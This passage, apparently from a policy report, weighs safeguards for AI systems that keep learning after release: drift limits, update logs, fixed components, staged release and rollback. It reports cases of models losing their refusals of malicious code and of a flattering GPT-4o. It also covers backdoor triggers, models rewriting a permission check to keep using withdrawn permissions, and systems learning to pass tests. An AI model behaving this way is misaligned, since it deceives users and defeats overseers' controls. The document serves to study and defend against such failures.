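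A limit like this would easily have caught the coding model that Shao and colleagues studied, which almost stopped refusing to write malicious code as it trained itself. It would have missed the flattering version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI had no measure of flattery to put a limit on. It would also have missed Qi and colleagues' model with hidden trigger words, unless the tests happened to include them. A limit can also fail if the checks are too far apart. The customer-service agent in Shao's simulation collapsed at about round 60, so a check every 100 rounds would have come too late.

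The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes researchers will eventually measure drift inside the model. If they could identify, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals, a developer could check them after every batch of updates and might see them weaken before the model's answers changed. Current methods mostly describe a model at one moment, and nobody has a mature way to follow such features through training.

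A system that is tested often may learn to pass the test if the questions end up in its training data. The developer therefore has to keep the questions out of that data and replace them from time to time.

### Update logs

Another proposal is to make developers record what a system learned and when. This would have helped Knight Capital if a program had compared the records for its eight servers, because one would have shown the old code. But records help little if nobody reads them, as happened with Knight's error emails.

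Logs are most useful for agents that learn by writing notes. If an agent writes that refunds earn good ratings, an engineer can find the note, see which task produced it and delete it, along with any later notes that the agent based on it. A log of weight updates can show that a model trained on a certain million conversations, but not which of them made it more likely to write malware. To find out, the developer would have to retrain from an earlier checkpoint with some of the data left out, perhaps many times.

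OpenAI knew what it had changed in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and it still released a version that flattered users. Logs would help outsiders more, because they could show, for example, how much Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its users.

### Keeping some parts fixed

Developers could also divide a system into a stable part that handles safety behaviour and a part that learns. This is hard to do within a single model because the same weights serve both purposes. Low-rank adaptation trains only a small set of added weights, but even these affect every answer.

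Even freezing the whole model is not enough to keep a system safe. Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused far fewer requests for malicious code after only its notes changed.

The idea works better when the fixed part sits outside the model and controls what the system can do, as Mao and colleagues' filter on saved skills did. In the experiment on permission checks, the language models rewrote the check to save time. If a separate program that they couldn't edit had looked up the current permission before every action, the faster version could not have kept using permissions that a manager had withdrawn. These lookups would have made it somewhat slower. A person would also need to update the fixed program when the rules changed, so it would carry the ordinary risks of static software.

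An outside barrier can protect only what someone has thought to protect. It could stop an agent from sending out a customer's files, but it would do little to stop a chatbot from telling people what they want to hear.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a developer gives an update to a small group first and widens the group if nothing goes wrong. This would have prevented most of the damage from CrowdStrike's update, because the first few computers would have crashed within minutes. It would not have prevented Knight Capital's losses, which came from running old and new code side by side, as every staged release does for a while.

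Trying a new version on a first group of users depends on that group noticing the problem, and GPT-4o's trial users liked the flattering version. Tests of each new version, such as Cursor's, could also miss slow drift, because there may never be an obvious moment to stop.

Rollback limits how long a bad version stays in use. OpenAI, for example, restored the old GPT-4o in about a day. A developer that has published its weights can't do the same, because other people keep their copies. Rollback also doesn't undo what a system has already done, such as Mythos 5 reaching real organisations during the UK's hacking exercises.

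Sometimes the old version is no longer safe either. Afdideh and colleagues have a separate category for this situation, in which the system rejects the new model and raises an alarm about the one in use. They produced it in their sepsis simulation by corrupting a large batch of data. The retrained model then found only 42.8 per cent of cases, and the model in use failed on the same batch. A real hospital could face the same situation if its patients or record-keeping changed enough. It would have no safe version to go back to, and would need staff who can still recognise sepsis without the software.
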